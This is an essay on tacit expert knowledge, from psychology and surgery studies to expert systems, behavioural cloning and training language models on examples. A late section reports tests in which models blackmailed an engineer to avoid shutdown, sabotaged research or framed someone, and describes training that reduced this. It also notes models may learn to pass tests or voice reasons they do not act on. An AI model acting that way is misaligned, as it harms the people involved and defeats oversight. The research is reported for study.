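Developers often ask judges to explain their choices, partly to make them think harder. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two experiments showing that this can make judgments worse. In the first, 49 college students tasted strawberry jams, and the researchers asked some of them to analyze why they felt as they did about each one. These students' preferences matched experts' ratings less well than those of students who just tasted and chose.

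In the second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, while others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. The second group's task resembles filling in a rubric, so a long list of criteria may also distract a judge who would otherwise choose well.

According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching guide to the jam experiment, the likely reason is that the students concentrated on noticeable but irrelevant features. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that people can change their first opinion if they happen to have a reason against it in mind. They assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, which analysis can then disturb. A nurse who has to justify her choice might similarly pick the reply that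 mentions the patient's medication, because that is easier to point to than a well-judged pause.

The students may not have been making mistakes, however, since someone who disagrees with an expert about jam may just have different tastes. Students also have few words for describing jam, so giving reasons might do less harm to the judgment of a nurse who is used to discussing patients. The type of explanation matters too, since people in Lagnado's study rated the clues they used and their accuracy didn't change. Developers could avoid most of the risk by recording the nurse's choice before asking for her reasons.

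### Verdicts without reasons

People may have no reasons to give for a moral judgment. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues studied this with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have protected sex while traveling abroad. They wrote the story so that nobody is harmed. At first, 80% of participants said that what the siblings did was not OK. An interviewer then challenged their justifications. Even after participants had failed to find a satisfactory one, only 32% said that it was OK. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

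In a follow-up, half of the participants also had to do a task that took up some of their attention. These participants were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts did not change. If they had reached their verdicts by reasoning, one would expect the distraction to affect the verdicts too. Many psychologists took the story of Julie and Mark as support for David Hume's view that moral judgments come from feelings rather than reasoning.

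Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that the participants did have reasons. The story says that the siblings come to no harm, but readers don't have to believe it. A participant who thinks that sex between siblings is likely to hurt them in the end has a good reason to condemn it, although the interviewer will reject that reason as contrary to the story. Royzman and colleagues found 14 people who had no supporting reason of their own, and only 3 of them disapproved of what the siblings did. Participants may also have taken "not OK" to mean that society forbids it, which is true and needs no further defense.

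Newell and Shanks raised a similar objection about the shoppers and their stockings. In both cases, the researchers decided in advance which reasons would count, then concluded that people had none. A developer could make the same mistake with the nurse. Suppose she rejects a reply because it would frighten the patient, and the developer tells her that the patient in this example was not frightened. If she still rejects it, she may be stubborn or may have good grounds to doubt what he has told her about the patient.

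Asking a nurse about the person rather than the act might bring out more of what she knows. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often dumbfounded about acts that were offensive but harmless than about harmful ones. But they were dumbfounded much less often when they had to justify a judgment of the character of the person who had committed the offensive act. A nurse who can't say what is wrong with a reply might therefore be able to describe what kind of colleague would give it, and why she would not want that colleague on her ward.

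## Field studies of drawing knowledge out of experts

The right questions can also bring out more of what a surgeon knows. Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, filmed three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon opens an airway by cutting through the front of the neck. They compared what the experts said with a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 71% of the 14 points of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

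The researchers then interviewed the same experts about the procedure. The experts described 44% of the steps on the list without prompting and 66% with prompting.

### How cognitive task analysis works

The interviews used cognitive task analysis, a method that uses structured questions and observation to draw out steps and decisions that experts leave unsaid. Analysts may watch people work, ask them to think aloud, question them about a recording, or go over a critical incident with them, according to *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*.

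Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, studied how surgeons teach colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked three surgeons to teach the procedure to junior doctors as thoroughly as possible, and filmed the lessons. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything missing. An interviewer then reviewed the film and asked questions about the surgeon's decisions. The researchers turned the answers into checklists and scored the original lessons against them. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, but the most thorough of them explained how to do only half the steps and mentioned 43% of the decisions.

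Some interviews start from an outline of the task. In *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (2017), Morozova, Martindale and Currie asked four transplant surgeons to break the operation into three to six steps and say which ones took the most thought. They then asked for examples, the cues the surgeons relied on and the reasons a novice would struggle. The answers contained knowledge that is not hard to put into words once somebody asks. For instance, the surgeons explained that they might start operating before the donor liver arrived if they trusted the colleague who had removed it. They also said that new surgeons hesitate to ask for senior assistants because they fear for their reputation.

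The surgeons had trouble recalling cases in which their skill had prevented a complication. A nurse might have the same trouble recalling her best conversations, in which a frightened patient calmed down and nothing else happened. Recordings would help, but this kind of work is slow. The colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours.

### What the checklists miss

Each of these studies involved only a few surgeons, and the colonoscopy and transplant studies each drew theirs from a single institution. A surgeon counted as omitting a step may have done the procedure differently from the colleagues whose interviews shaped the list. In the colonoscopy study, a single analyst drew up the list, so nobody knows whether another would have produced the same one. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two surgical societies, recommends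 having surgeons at several institutions review the videos, which should reduce the effect of local habits.

The lists contain only steps that some surgeon managed to describe, and adding more surgeons would not solve this problem. If no surgeon can put a step into words, it won't be on the list, and no one will be counted as having left it out. The studies therefore show how much experts leave unsaid, but not how much of it they are unable to say. Even the steps that experts still missed after prompting had presumably come from another surgeon's interview.

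Naming a decision is also different from teaching someone to make it. One item on the colonoscopy list is to determine how much you can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads this learns there is a limit but not what it feels like. An incomplete description can still help. Sullivan and colleagues cite two randomized trials in which surgical trainees learned better from courses based on cognitive task analysis.

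### One minute of chick sexing

Chick sexing is a stricter test because a chick's sex doesn't depend on what experts say about it. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on their feed, but a rooster's comb appears only after about a month. A professional sexer opens a day-old chick's vent and looks for about half a second at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim to have no idea how they decide in many cases.

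The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at published pictures of the beads on and off for almost two decades without seeing how males and females differed. Then a newspaper article led him to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe watching Carlson work, interviewing him and asking him to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the shapes for Carlson, who agreed that these showed a chick's sex.

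They explained the rule on a single page, telling novices to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above them. In males this area would look round, "like a ball or watermelon", and in females it would look either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

To test the page of instructions, students and faculty members at two universities sorted 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Participants at one university then read the page for about a minute. Both groups sorted the pictures again in a different order, without being told which of their first answers were right. Five professionals also sorted the pictures.

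| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The researchers also compared how often the novices and the professionals got each picture right. Before the instructions, the correlation between the two groups was 0.21, so a picture that was hard for one group was often easy for the other. Afterwards it was 0.82, which suggests that the novices had learned from the page something close to the professionals' way of judging, rather than a different method that also worked. All five professionals got one female wrong because the angle of the picture made her bead look convex, which is the mistake one would expect from someone using the rule.

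### Why words were enough, and where they ran out

The page worked so quickly because the novices could already tell round shapes from flat ones and only needed to know where to look. Horsey argues that people learn to recognize most things without instruction because their attention goes to the right features by itself. When people learn to sex chicks, somebody has to direct their attention. A rubric might likewise direct a language model to something it has already partly learned.

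The sexers could also partly explain their skill. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of the five remembered seeing simple diagrams during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work, and the skill may have seemed impossible to explain partly because people taught it with little explanation.

The novices' 84% does not mean they could replace the professionals. The pictures came from a guide to rare and difficult types. Two of the nine male pictures showed types that make up 64% of males, and another two showed types that make up less than 1%. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals scored 84% and the instructed novices 90%. The professionals do far better than that at work, probably because they can vary the pressure on a live chick until the shape of the bead becomes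 clear. They had also never seen pictures of the beads before the test. The novices had never held a chick, and opening the vent requires manual skill and can harm the bird if done too slowly.

Even 90% accuracy would have been too low for hatchery work. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid chick sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. Someone who sorted 1,000 birds with 90% accuracy would have earned $9 and owed $35. To break even, a sexer had to be right 35 times out of 36, or about 97% of the time.

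Professionals said they reached 95% accuracy after two or three months but needed two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types in which the bead's shape is unclear. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers recognize these by matching them to types they have seen before, much as players of the sugar factory game may have relied on remembered cases. They suggest that an album of labeled pictures could have taught the rare types much faster. So a sentence or two could teach people to handle the common types, but they would probably still need examples for the rest.

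Chick sexing may also be unusually easy to explain, because a single visible feature settles most cases. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that some tasks have no such feature, and that people then have to weigh many cues at once or compare each case with typical ones. If McDowell is right about kindness, the nurse's work has no such feature either. Researchers would also find it harder to test what she says, because they would have no equivalent of cutting the bird open, which sexers could do to settle a disagreement.

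### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers tried to put experts' knowledge into programs, typically as if-then rules. These programs became known as expert systems. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from his group's work at Stanford that a program's performance depended mainly on the amount of knowledge it contained and much less on its reasoning method. Obtaining the knowledge was therefore "the bottleneck problem". Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but he thought someone else could uncover this knowledge by patiently taking the expert through many specific cases.

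His group did this with a program called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers went through 100 cases with a specialist and arrived at 55 rules, none of which appeared in any medical textbook. While developing the rules, they tested them on further cases, and the specialist was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps in the rules and the wrong diagnoses they produced. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be. The specialist had spent less than 50 hours with the engineers.

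Another Stanford program, TEIRESIAS, used experts' disagreement to improve the rules of MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections. When a doctor disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS took him back through MYCIN's reasoning until he found the mistake, then helped him correct or add a rule. Similarly, a developer could show the nurse a reply that scores well on her rubric but that she dislikes, and ask her which criterion is wrong or missing.

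Researchers could also have a program learn rules from an expert's decisions instead of asking the expert for them. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) compared the two approaches. The researchers wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. A program learned the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 test cases, the rules written from descriptions ranked the correct disease first 71.8% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the learned rules.

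The pathologists left out less than these figures suggest. Their rules included the right disease among the suggestions in 96.9% of cases, so the main problem was ranking them. The researchers themselves chose to count the most important symptoms as 80% of the evidence and confirming ones as 20%, which may have contributed to the errors. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that experts had also supplied some of the learning program's starting knowledge.

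Ben-David and Mandel ran their own comparison without this help. Fourteen business students each graded about 95 imaginary lecturers based on four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude toward students. The students then wrote rules for how they had graded, which took most of them over an hour. On a five-point scale, the rules missed the students' own grades by roughly 1.1 points. Neural networks trained on each student's other grades missed by 0.6, and simple weighted sums missed by about 0.7.

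But the students were not experts and had only one chance to write their rules, whereas PUFF's specialist could correct his rules after seeing them fail. Developers who judged the nurse's rubric by her first draft would probably underestimate how much she can explain.

### Learning to fly from a pilot's records

Flying may be harder to put into rules than diagnosis, because much of it consists of small, quick movements. For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie modified a flight simulator to record these movements and had a program learn rules from the records, rather than asking pilots to explain them. This was an early use of behavioral cloning.

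*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the method. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from takeoff through two turns to landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator recorded the movement along with the plane's state slightly earlier, including its speed, height and angle, because pilots take time to react. The records contained about 90,000 events. The researchers kept each pilot's data separate because people fly differently. For example, one pilot may hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle, and another by tilting the nose up and down.

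They divided the flight into seven stages and had a program learn a decision tree for each of four controls in each stage, or 28 trees per pilot. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple questions. One tree for takeoff worked like this:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, keep the stick level.
- Otherwise, pull the stick back once the plane is moving.

Because of the built-in delay, the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle. In a left turn, one tree tilted the wings while another pulled the nose up, pulling harder when the wings were tilted more steeply. The trees were not directly connected, but together they produced a coordinated turn that nobody had described to the program.

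The researchers gave both the pilots and the learning program the seven stages of the flight, and they wrote the code that switched from one stage to the next by hand. The plan for the flight was easy to put into words, so only the handling of the controls had to come from recorded examples.

### Why the copy flew more smoothly

The autopilot that used these trees flew very smoothly, without many of the unnecessary movements in the pilots' records. The researchers called this the clean-up effect. Michie and two colleagues had reported it in 1990. Later autopilots for a simulated F-16 fighter also kept tighter control than the person they had learned from.

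Bain and Sammut attribute the effect to pruning, which means removing branches of a tree that make little difference to its accuracy. Suppose that in 100 similar moments a pilot pulls the stick back 95 times and, through inattention, pushes it forward 5 times. An unpruned tree might grow extra branches to reproduce the 5 mistakes, while a pruned tree would pull the stick back every time. Goldberg's models of clinicians did better than the clinicians themselves for much the same reason.

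But pruning can make a common mistake worse. If the pilot had pushed the stick the wrong way 60 times out of 100, the pruned tree would do it every time. The engineers also set each control to the average of several recent values, so some of the smoothness may not have come from learning.

The researchers could also easily decide how much to prune. They removed more and more branches until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, and a crash in the simulator did no harm. A developer who wants to clean up a copy of the nurse has no comparable test, and might remove a response that she rarely gives but a few patients badly need.

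The clones could fail completely in situations that the pilots had not encountered, as the mathematical results on copying would suggest. Their rules were also often too long and complicated to understand, so the researchers had transferred some of the pilots' skill to a machine without producing an explanation that people could use.

Later researchers tried to fix both problems by separating what the pilot wanted from how the pilot achieved it. Stirling asked experts only for rough estimates of how strongly each control affected each goal, and had a program work out which controls to use, including when some failed. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut had a program learn the pilot's goals separately from the skill of reaching them. Their clones were easier to understand and could fly a route that included new maneuvers.

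A developer could try the same division with the nurse. She may be able to say that she first tries to find out what the patient fears and then tries to make sure he doesn't feel alone with it, even if she can't explain how she chooses her words. The developer could write down those goals and use her conversations to teach the model how to pursue them.

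## Training models on examples when no one scores the output

The pilots in the flight simulator never scored the autopilots that learned from them. Developers can train language models the same way, usually with supervised fine-tuning. This teaches a model to predict what an expert would write next, but not to compare two of its own answers and prefer the better one. Researchers have tried to add this ability by training a judge on the same examples, so people still don't have to score any outputs.

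### Learning to pass for an expert

One such method comes from Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*. A single language model does two jobs. As the policy, it reads a question, reasons in writing and gives an answer. As the critic, it reads the question with two answers, one from the policy and one from an expert, and says which is the expert's. Both jobs improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each round has four steps:

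1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question that an expert has already answered.
2. The critic compares each one with the expert's answer.
3. Training makes the answers that fooled the critic more likely.
4. Training also makes the critic's correct verdicts more likely.

In an earlier design, the critic saw one answer at a time. As the policy's answers approached the expert's, the critic's verdicts, and so the rewards, became random. Cai and colleagues therefore showed it both answers side by side and let it declare a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic gets 1 for correctly picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. A pick with a 52% chance of being right gets 0.52 on average, so a tie is better, but a pick with a 70% chance is better than a tie. The policy gets 0.6 for a tie, so an answer as good as the expert's brings a steady reward instead of a random win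 or loss.

The experiments tested the method on small Qwen2.5 models, using three tasks. The first was Countdown, a number puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. Checking a solution to this puzzle is much easier than finding one. The second task used DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, and the answer key supplied the expert answers. Checking an answer there often means solving the problem again. The third task used about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a short request for each poem, and the model learned to write poems in response to such requests. GPT-5 then scored each new poem and also chose between it and the published one.

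| Training | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poems, score out of 100 | Poems, preferred to the published one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Best other method without a verifier | 40.4% | 49.3% | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| Policy and critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

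The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion. The other methods included training the model to prefer the expert's answers to its own, and rewarding it for reasoning that made the expert's answer more likely.

Fine-tuning on the examples did not help on DeepMath, probably because they contained final answers without any working. The critic's rewards led the model to develop its own working. On Countdown, the model trained with a critic was given the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6 and tried one combination after another until it reached 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. Its score rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. The fine-tuned model did not search this way, and its score stayed at 40.7% regardless of the limit.

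The nurse's written replies also leave out her reasoning. A model trained this way might develop its own way of arriving at such replies, without anyone asking her to explain hers. But Cai and colleagues still used scores to choose the final model. For every task, they kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, as judged by a verifier or by GPT-5. This choice matters most for poetry, where the quality of the poems went up and down during training. A developer working with the nurse's replies would need some other way to decide when to stop training.

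### Quality or authorship

The critic's task is to recognize who wrote an answer, and the easiest clues may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the nurse calls her patient "love" in 90% of her replies, and the model does so in 10%. She asks what the patient fears in 60% of her replies, and the model asks in 50%. If the critic sees equal numbers of replies from each, a reply containing "love" is hers with probability

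0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%,

while a reply that asks about fear is hers with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%.

The policy can therefore fool the critic most easily by using the word "love". Once it uses the word as often as she does, the critic must rely on another difference to tell its replies from hers. If training goes well, only the differences that are hard to imitate remain, which may include how well a reply suits the patient.

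Cai and colleagues found that the policy could cycle through a fixed set of tricks, because the critic got worse at catching old ones as it learned to catch new ones. To prevent this, they took half of the critic's cases from earlier rounds. Without this step, training became unstable and the critic eventually labeled everything a tie. The smallest model's score on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning.

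Having a critic choose among answers that all come from the model tests whether the critic has learned more than how to tell who wrote an answer. Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament in which the critic compared the model's answers in pairs until one was left. With 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, the largest model's accuracy rose from about 58% to 68%, so the critic must have learned something about correct mathematics. Tournaments improved the poems much less. GPT-5's average score for the largest model's poems rose only from 77.3 to 79.2, and they still beat the published ones 25% of the time.

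The model's poems may have been too similar for the choice to matter. But the two tasks also differ in that a poem, like a nurse's reply, is full of its author's habits, while an answer such as "y = x" looks the same whoever wrote it.

The critic writes out its reasons before each verdict, but Cai and colleagues report that it is still hard to extract a short, stable set of criteria for good answers from those reasons, partly because the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. A developer who used this method to get around the nurse's unstated standard could end up with another standard that nobody can state.

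Fanconi and colleagues tried to make their judge ignore authorship. They trained it on expert examples, but counted the model's reasoning as good too if it reached the same final answer as the expert's. They also inserted errors into some of the expert's reasoning and counted the results as bad. The good and bad examples then each included writing in both styles, so style was a much poorer clue to quality.

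They used this judge to train three models on three sets of questions, covering school mathematics, medicine and general science. The judge could score every token, one token in 15 or only the last. With the best setting for each pairing of model and question set, their method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine. In its best result on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 85.8%. The count of seven slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers picked the settings after seeing the results. The choice made a large difference, and the same model got only 38.4% of the mathematics questions right when the judge scored every token.

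Neither safeguard would be easy to apply to the nurse's replies. They have no final answer to compare, since two good replies may have little in common. A developer could spoil some replies on purpose, for instance by adding a promise the staff can't keep. But he would have to know what makes a reply bad, so he could teach the judge only about mistakes that someone can describe.

### Telling the teacher what the learner has missed

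A few words from the learner can change what an expert demonstrates. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

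In their model, the probability that she demonstrates a particular movement τ is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ measures some feature of the movement (such as its distance from the laptop), θᵢ is how much she cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. If she paid no attention to the laptop, βᵢ is zero and θᵢ drops out of the formula. Her demonstrations then fit any value of θᵢ equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help determine it.

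Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If the teacher always holds the cup at nearly the same angle, she is probably controlling the angle. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely, the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for another demonstration.

To test whether such a request helps, they had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Everyone knew the four aims: hold the mug level, carry it low over the table, and steer clear of both the laptop and any people. The robot started with demonstrations that neglected one aim, either the distance from people or the distance from the laptop. Each participant taught it in three ways:

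- The robot simply asked for a demonstration.
- The robot first showed how it would do the task, then asked for a demonstration.
- The robot named the aim it was unsure about, then asked for a demonstration that focused on that aim.

In the last case the robot always named the right aim, because the researchers had supplied it. After training, they scored the robot's preferred movements on a scale based on the range from the worst available movement to the best. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the aim, but fell by 0.018 when it just asked and by 0.016 when it showed its own attempt first.

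The improvement was only about 2% of the range, and most of it seems to have come from telling the learning program what each demonstration was meant to show, rather than from better demonstrations. When the robot had named an aim, the program gave the new demonstrations more weight for that aim and the old ones more weight for the rest. When the researchers turned this weighting off, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When they used the weighting for all three ways of teaching, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant.

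The request did change how people taught, though. Most participants said they had emphasized the aim that the robot named, whereas those who watched its attempt often misjudged what was wrong. The spread between participants on the aims that the robot had not named was also 1.1 to 3.4 times as large as with the other ways of teaching, which suggests that they were controlling those aims less. They may just have been following instructions, since the researchers had told them to focus on what the robot didn't understand.

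On average, participants kept the mug hardly any farther from the person or laptop that the robot had named, and they disagreed more about how far away to keep it. The spread in distance from people rose from 0.022 when the robot just asked to 0.099 when it named the aim. Some participants thought the robot wanted them to show a safe working distance, while others kept the mug as far away as they could.

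If a developer tells the nurse that the model doesn't understand when to mention pain relief, she may write replies that show clearly when to mention it but are less careful about everything else. If he adds them to her ordinary replies without recording what he told her, the model will learn the carelessness too.

The same team's follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had twelve participants choose between pairs of simulated movements, ten times for each task, instead of giving demonstrations. Naming the neglected aim again improved what the robot learned, and participants found the questions easier. But in simulations where the robot was unsure about only one aim, the benefit peaked after a few answers and then shrank. The simulated teachers considered only the named aim, so their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others.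 One human participant raised the same problem, saying she was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named aim.

### Teaching Claude why

Researchers at Anthropic have compared several kinds of examples of good conduct. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which language models, including its own model Claude, sometimes behaved very badly when faced with fictional dilemmas. In one test, some models resorted to blackmail after learning that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they tried to train this behavior away.

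Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so nobody scored the model's answers during training. But Claude, rather than human experts, wrote the examples, and Claude or another model often checked or edited them before they were used. The experiments therefore show which examples work well, but provide less evidence about how much of a person's tacit skill examples can pass on.

The test measured how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when tempted to. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time on average. Kutasov and colleagues first invented thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had resisted, but the rate fell only to 15%. Choosing the examples with the model that scored Claude's answers in ordinary training worked even less well. The researchers think this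 scoring model was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

Next, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the examples, telling it to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and object openly to unfair rules. They removed these instructions before training. Claude resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss the ethics. In one example, it could have altered performance data that gave an unfair picture of its work. It explained that altering the data would be falsification, and decided to complain about the unfair comparison through proper channels. Training on such examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

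Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this conclusion, though imperfectly, because the instructions may have changed what Claude did as well as how it explained itself. For example, complaining openly is a different action from ignoring the temptation.

Training on examples less like the test achieved the same result with far less data. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. For instance, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior to about 1%, compared with 85 million tokens of examples similar to the test.

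The quality of the advice made a large difference. Claude drafted each reply, then reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. The constitution is a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, neither of which looked like conversations with Claude. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they count only blackmail and come from models at an earlier stage of training.

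The stories rarely resembled the test. In many of them, an AI character sets a boundary or stays calm in a difficult but ordinary conversation, and the narrator describes what the character thinks and feels. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure why this worked, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.

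A model could score low on the test just because it has learned to pass it, so Kutasov and colleagues also used automated audits, which look for many other kinds of bad behavior.

| Training material | Misbehavior on the test | Separate audits |
|---|---|---|
| Cases like the test | From 22% to 15% with right actions, or to 3% with reasons as well | No reduction in misbehavior |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | From 22% to about 1% | Least misbehavior of the models compared |
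| Documents about the constitution, with stories | From 65% to 19%, counting only blackmail | Documents and fine-tuning improved every measure |

Training on cases like the test can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic trained two public models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

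The benefit of the documents also persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which suggests that examples and scores can be used together. But the audits cover a limited set of situations, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's smaller models.

### How far the lessons carry

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that had generalized best and had also found one that didn't generalize well. But it suggests that their best results are not typical.

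Lindsey also reports that the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell whether a model trained on good reasons is acting on them or has only learned to write them down. Kutasov and colleagues found a hint of the second possibility. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

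Sometimes a model learns much more from examples than anyone meant to teach. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that training a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more susceptible. His leading explanation is that the examples change the model's idea of the character it is playing.

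If he is right, a model trained on the nurse's replies might also infer what sort of person writes like that, and so learn patience or honesty that no one had described to it. It could also infer an unwelcome trait. If she avoids discussing death with a few patients who have asked her not to, and the examples leave out their request, the model might infer that she is evasive.

### Do some values pass only through examples?

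These results are evidence against the idea that good conduct can be taught only by example. Training Claude on examples of right actions had little effect, while training it on examples with reasons, or examples revised to fit written principles, had much more. But the fairest test would train one model on examples from people who behave well and can't fully explain how, and another on the best written account those people could give, then compare the two models in new situations. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence for any particular value is indirect.

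Tact is an obvious candidate for training on examples. Some of the stories in Kutasov and colleagues' training material show an AI character handling a conversation gracefully, but the results they report for these stories are about blackmail and similar misconduct. The study of filmed hospice consultations is more relevant because its analysts put many of the doctors' tacit practices into words. They still paired these descriptions with video clips when teaching. So words can convey some of what makes a person tactful, and examples probably add to it.

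Knowing when to refuse is the case with the most direct evidence. Claude learned to resist temptation much better from examples with reasons than from examples of resistance alone, so explanations can convey at least part of this ability. However, seeing that blackmail is wrong takes no fine judgment, and many refusals are closer calls. A man who asks how much morphine would be too much for his dying father may be afraid of making a mistake, or may be thinking of ending his father's life. The test also counted only wrongful acts, so a model that refused every request could have got a perfect score.

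A sense of proportion, meaning how much weight to give each of several things that matter, may be the hardest of the three to put into words. Merker and colleagues' participants knew all four aims, but naming one gave the robot no information about how to balance it against the rest. Similarly, the plant pathologists' rules usually included the right disease but often ranked it too low. Besides giving examples, people can convey information about the balance by choosing between two whole movements with all the aims in mind. The nurse might likewise reveal her sense of proportion by choosing between replies, if she can judge them well.

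Language models have also seen a great many examples before any of this training begins, which complicates the question. The text they first learn from includes novels, letters, advice columns and arguments between strangers, in which people are tactful or clumsy and others react. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that Claude draws on human concepts by default because human text played such a large role in its training. Some of these early examples are bad. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned how an AI system behaves under threat partly from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

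A written principle may therefore work because the model has already read about many people who acted on it. Even if a value can be learned only from examples, a developer may not need to collect new ones, because a sentence that points to the right examples the model has already read may be enough. The nurse's own examples would add most where little has been written, such as how long she waits before she speaks and what her patients do next. Her typed replies also leave out these details.

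## Experiments with written criteria and expert scores

An expert may not need to describe everything she knows if a sentence can prompt a model to use something it has already learned. Researchers have tested this by giving models experts' criteria, scores or full evaluations, then measuring how much of the experts' judgment the models learned.

### Nine experts and their stated criteria

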